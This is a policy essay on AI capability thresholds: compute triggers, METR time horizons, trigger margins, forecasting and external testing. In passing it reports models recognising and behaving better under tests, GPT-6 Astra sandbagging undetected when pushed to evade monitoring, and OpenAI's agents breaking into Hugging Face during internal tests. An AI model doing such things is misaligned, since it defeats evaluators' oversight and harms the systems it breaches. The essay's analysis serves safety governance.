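| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
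| In effect since | August 2025 | January 2026 |

In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The European threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". A developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

For a language model of the usual kind, a common estimate of the computation is:

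operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the European threshold and less than half the Californian one.

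Computation thresholds appealed to legislators because developers can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, so the duties can start before anybody has a dangerous model. Officials can check the amount from records of the hardware and how long it ran. The thresholds also spare small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. When lawmakers were setting the thresholds, the models trained with the most computation were generally the most capable.

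The connection between computation and capability has since become looser. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls to an eighth in two years, so a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using 1.25 × 10²⁵. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics problems. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold.

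Developers also get better results by letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it, which doesn't increase its training computation. And more capable models don't always take more computation to train. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 kept a computation trigger but used it mostly to require disclosure, which is a better use for such a rough measure. Lawmakers can use a count of operations to decide which companies must examine their models, but the count can't show whether a particular model would help someone make a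 weapon. To assess that risk, SB 53 relies on large developers' own thresholds, which they must describe in their published frameworks. OpenAI therefore has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal compliance and depends on the computation thresholds in law, while its Preparedness Framework doesn't.

SB 53 gives legal force to the wording of a company's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for models it classified as High capability. Both sides agreed that the model was High, but OpenAI said the protections were required only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording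 was ambiguous.

### When tests stop giving clear answers

A capability threshold works best while models fail the tests. If a model can't complete the easier steps in making a weapon, it almost certainly can't complete the whole process. Passing doesn't prove that it can, but it removes one reason to think it can't, so the company needs a harder test. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a more capable model. OpenAI's replacement tested models on 20 software flaws, and it will also become outdated as those flaws enter later models' training data.

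In 2023 Anthropic hoped its tests would give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of a threshold in effective computation, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. In October 2024 it reported that its tests in one area couldn't establish such a margin, because nobody could reliably predict how much more training would bring a model to the threshold. Without that prediction, a company can't be sure of preparing in time. Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had omitted simple ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so they may have underestimated what the model could do.

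Since then Anthropic has stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argues that its most accurate tests change too often, and that a fixed list could miss new dangers. The change probably improves each assessment, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to compare decisions from year to year or notice if the standard has changed.

A newer difficulty is that models may recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result. It also doesn't show that the model can tell a test from real work, since it might consider the same possibility just as often during real work.

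If a model does behave better under suspicion, the effect on a test could be large. Suppose that a model exceeds its permissions in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't, and that it suspects one 96% of the time during testing. The testers would measure:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

If the model never had that suspicion in ordinary use, the true rate there would be 10%, about seven times the rate the testers measured.

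Capability tests can also understate a model's ability if it deliberately performs badly. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, though that doesn't show it would do so unprompted. High scores are less open to this doubt because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser. The evidence that Astra had reached the Critical threshold is therefore more trustworthy than a finding that another model had not. In alignment tests, bad results deserve more trust, because a model that recognises a test has good reason to behave well. OpenAI therefore had good grounds for believing the results when GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved in such tests.

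## What would make an AI capability threshold more reliable?

A capability threshold should trigger safeguards well before a model becomes dangerous, because newer models can be several times more capable by the next test. At recent growth rates, a company that tests twice a year and needs three months to build safeguards would have to act at about a fifth of the capability level it considers dangerous. Better measures and outside testers would also help, but they make thresholds harder to agree on and enforce, so some crude thresholds are worth keeping.

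### One measure for each danger

Capability thresholds would be more reliable if they were set separately for each area, because a single scale obscures how uneven AI's abilities are. For example, AI solved famous mathematical problems while agents still needed help with a day's ordinary research. With separate thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and automated research, a company can strengthen its safeguards in one area before AI reaches the thresholds in the others. The main AI companies already set separate thresholds.

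Dividing abilities even further may help. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests of judgement relevant to automating AI research. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were improving, though, with METR rating recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A threshold for automated research that relied only on coding tests would miss this weakness.

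A list of separate dangers protects only against the ones somebody thought to include. The US Navy left the reactor of its new submarine off its list of critical technologies, so nobody had to prove that the reactor was ready. A model could also combine abilities that each fall below their own threshold. For example, it might be persuasive enough to obtain a password and skilled enough at hacking to exploit it. Companies therefore also need broad tests for dangers they haven't listed.

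### METR's time horizon

A pass/fail test shows whether a model has reached a threshold, but a continuous measure can also show how quickly models are approaching it. The best-known continuous measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes them much sooner.

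METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours (√(1 × 4) = 2). A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

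ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

The figures below come from METR, the papers *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), and a forecaster's essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. They are only roughly comparable because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026.

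| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a commentary on METR's revised estimates, puts more recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

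METR's measure has been unreliable for the best models since May 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that such models couldn't do. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time horizon is therefore a better measure of how fast AI is improving than of whether a model has passed a threshold such as 20 hours.

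Equal multiples of the time horizon represent unequal gains in ability, much as the steps between technology readiness levels (TRLs) are unequal. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons at an 80% success rate with horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from other test scores. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which makes it harder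 to correct for than a constant gap. The gap is a good reason to doubt that a long benchmark horizon means AI can replace researchers. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can often check automatically whether an attack worked, much as METR scores its tasks.

The success rate used in a threshold should also depend on the danger the threshold is meant to catch. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 4 hours and its 80% horizon is 1 hour. On METR's curve, its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, so it would succeed at a 64-hour task about 6% of the time. That rate is useless to an employer, but an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts probably help less than this in practice, because a model often gets the same result each time it tries a task. On tasks near its horizon,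 GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

### How early should the trigger be?

Suppose an ability doubles every four months and a company tests its models every six. A model that is just below the trigger at one test could have successors 2.8 times as capable by the next:

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

To catch them in time, the company has to set the trigger at 1/2.8, or about 35%, of the level of concern. If it then needs three months to build the safeguards, it has to allow for nine months of growth. That is a factor of 2^(9/4), or 4.8, so the trigger falls to about 21%. The general formula is:

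trigger = level of concern × 2^(−(months between tests + months to build safeguards) / doubling time in months)

If the company were worried about a time horizon of 40 hours, it would have to act at 14 hours if the safeguards were ready and at 8.4 hours if they weren't.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Growth to allow for | Trigger, as a share of the level of concern |
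|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | None | 2.8-fold | 35% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4.8-fold | 21% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months | 2-fold | 50% |
| 7 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2.4-fold | 41% |
| 2 months | 6 months | 3 months | 23-fold | 4% |

The trigger should be lower still if the measure is imprecise. If the true horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, the trigger falls from 21% to 9% of the dangerous horizon, or 3.7 hours in the example. Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed that trigger in November 2025, even if the company thought only a 40-hour horizon was dangerous. The main drawback of a wide margin is that the company pays for safeguards and refuses legitimate requests long before it has to.

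A company can set a higher trigger if it tests more often or builds the safeguards in advance. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and Schaake, is a useful example. Companies that follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act must run quick tests throughout a model's life, at points they can define by training computation or stage of development as well as by date. Before release, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they must also quantify their safety margin and allow for gaps in their tests.

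### Faster growth and missed abilities

The margin fails if growth speeds up. Suppose the company has set its trigger at 21% of the level of concern, and the doubling time drops from four months to two just after a test. If a model scored just below the trigger on that test, its successor would reach the level of concern in four and a half months, before the next test. By the time the company had run that next test and built its safeguards, its newest model would be at 4.8 times the level of concern.

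Capabilities also rise in jumps as new models come out. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was 2.4 times as long. With a four-month doubling time, it would have been 1.5 times as long. Measurement error may explain some of the difference, but a company should test each important new model even if the next scheduled test is months away.

Growth could speed up further because AI now helps to develop AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much help it would take to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. For that to happen, better methods must arrive two to three times as fast, because some progress comes from extra computing power, which AI hasn't sped up. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output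 must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra argues that more capable models could then speed up research even more.

This is a simple model, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind its starting figure. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once a training method that companies have been rapidly expanding takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. A company can recalculate its margin after each test without knowing whether that prediction is right. But if the doubling time fell to two months, the trigger would drop to 4% of the level of concern, and the models already in use would probably be above it.

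No margin helps if the test doesn't measure the dangerous ability. A model's time horizon on software tasks is little evidence of whether it can help someone grow a pathogen. Even within software, difficulty may level off among very long tasks, as it does among tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, a model at 21% of the level of concern might already be able to do the dangerous task. Choosing that level is also a judgement about harm that hasn't happened, so it has the same weakness as the difficulty scores that engineers add to TRLs.

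### Can outsiders do the testing?

Independent tests would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient answer, as Tesla could when it declared its software Level 2 and OpenAI could when it graded its own research intern. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential evidence and let it publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic also made heavy redactions, saying that the details could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

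Even an independent assessment may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires the pace of progress to double. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which is compatible with both views. Under the precautionary standard it applied to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic should treat this threshold as crossed.

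Outside testers also lack capacity. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it doesn't cover every important release. Independent testing doesn't solve the problem of models recognising tests either. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and behave better as a result.

A body with legal authority could demand access that METR has to negotiate. Lawfare describes a proposed self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would bind every leading developer. Companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control it. Lawfare suggests guarding against this by carefully designing the organisation's governance and supervision, but the companies would still employ many of the people who understand the tests.

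### Dates with probabilities

People easily mistake a single date for a promise or a best guess, as they did with *AI 2027*. A range of dates with probabilities is more useful for planning. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that its models will reach a threshold by March 2027 and a 50% chance that they will by September. If its safeguards take three months to build and it will accept only a 10% risk of being late, it has to start in December 2026. If it had only the September date, it might not start until June.

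The European code of practice has companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

A range can still be too narrow. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would be about 68 hours by December, which is above the range. The older trend of doubling every seven months would give about 32 hours, which is inside it. METR's original tasks can't be used to tell which is closer because their results aren't reliable beyond 16 hours.

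One result can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are good, since an outcome given a 20% chance should still happen one time in five. A company could also give ranges so wide that it would almost never be wrong. Regulators would need many scorable forecasts from each company to tell which companies to trust.

### Reviewing the definitions

Definitions go out of date, and companies sometimes change them at convenient moments. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Scheduled reviews would make such changes less suspicious. Under the European code, each company assesses its safety framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. For each revision, the company records what changed, why and when, and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within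 five business days.

An AI ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, so a threshold's definition can become outdated within that time. More frequent reviews would keep definitions current but give companies more chances to weaken them. The code's change record makes revisions that suit a company visible but doesn't prevent them. A stricter rule could apply the old definition to any model already in training when a review begins, unless the change strengthens the safeguards.

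### Rules for the developer

Laws that set thresholds by training computation can miss capable models such as DeepSeek's R1. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also expect disputes about what to count, such as whether to include computation wasted when a training run fails and restarts. If states settled these disputes differently, similar laws could cover a model in one state and exempt it in another.

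Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. They estimate that five to ten American firms are developing the most advanced systems. Rules for the whole company could cover theft of research secrets and sabotage by employees, which may be unrelated to the size of a particular model. They could also cover internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI's main safeguards were still tied to release.

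Spending is also only a proxy for danger. A small company could build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by starting from one that a larger company had published. A law would still need some way to reach such a company, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose dropping every other kind of rule. A spending trigger also decides only who has to follow the rules, so somebody still has to test the models to know when they need stronger safeguards.

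### The case for simple thresholds

Simple thresholds are easier to agree on before anyone knows which company they will affect. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a separate legal category for the most advanced AI is one of the few concrete proposals that industry and government have mostly agreed on. The alternative to an imperfect threshold may be no stated threshold. ARI, an American advocacy group, says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of leading models based on criteria it hasn't specified. Companies can't prepare for unstated criteria, and the public can't check whether officials apply them fairly.

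Compute thresholds are also easier to enforce because, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out, computation is fairly easy to verify. If a law relied on time horizons, a company could dispute the human times, the choice of tasks or the curve, and an uncertainty factor of 2.3 would strengthen its case. A law that covers models above a certain size is also easier for most people to understand than one based on a 50% time horizon.

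But a simple threshold must remain a reasonable guide to danger, and training computation has become a less reliable guide. A sensible compromise is to use computation or spending to decide which companies must test their models, and more detailed measures to decide which safeguards each model needs. The law would have to set a minimum standard for those safeguards. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and no external standard prevented this.

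### How AI differs from cars and spacecraft

A carmaker usually improves one feature at a time, but a single training run can make an AI model better at biology, programming and persuasion at once. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. Regulators can confine a robotaxi to streets where the company has shown it is safe, but a general AI model has no such boundary because its users decide what to try.

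AI models can also spread much faster than robotaxis. Waymo took almost six years to reach 14 cities, which gave officials time to watch for problems, but a new model can reach users worldwide within days of its last safety test. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it the way carmakers recall a faulty car.

Testing an AI model also differs from testing a valve in BP's pressure chamber, because the model can recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Unlike a more mature valve, AI models now also help to invent their successors. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that enforcing rules on AI development is fundamentally different from controlling earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, because verification is difficult.

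Some of the differences make AI easier to control. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can add a filter or withdraw a function for every user at once, whereas a spacecraft's builders can rarely repair it after launch. OpenAI, for example, can widen or narrow access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions without changing the model.
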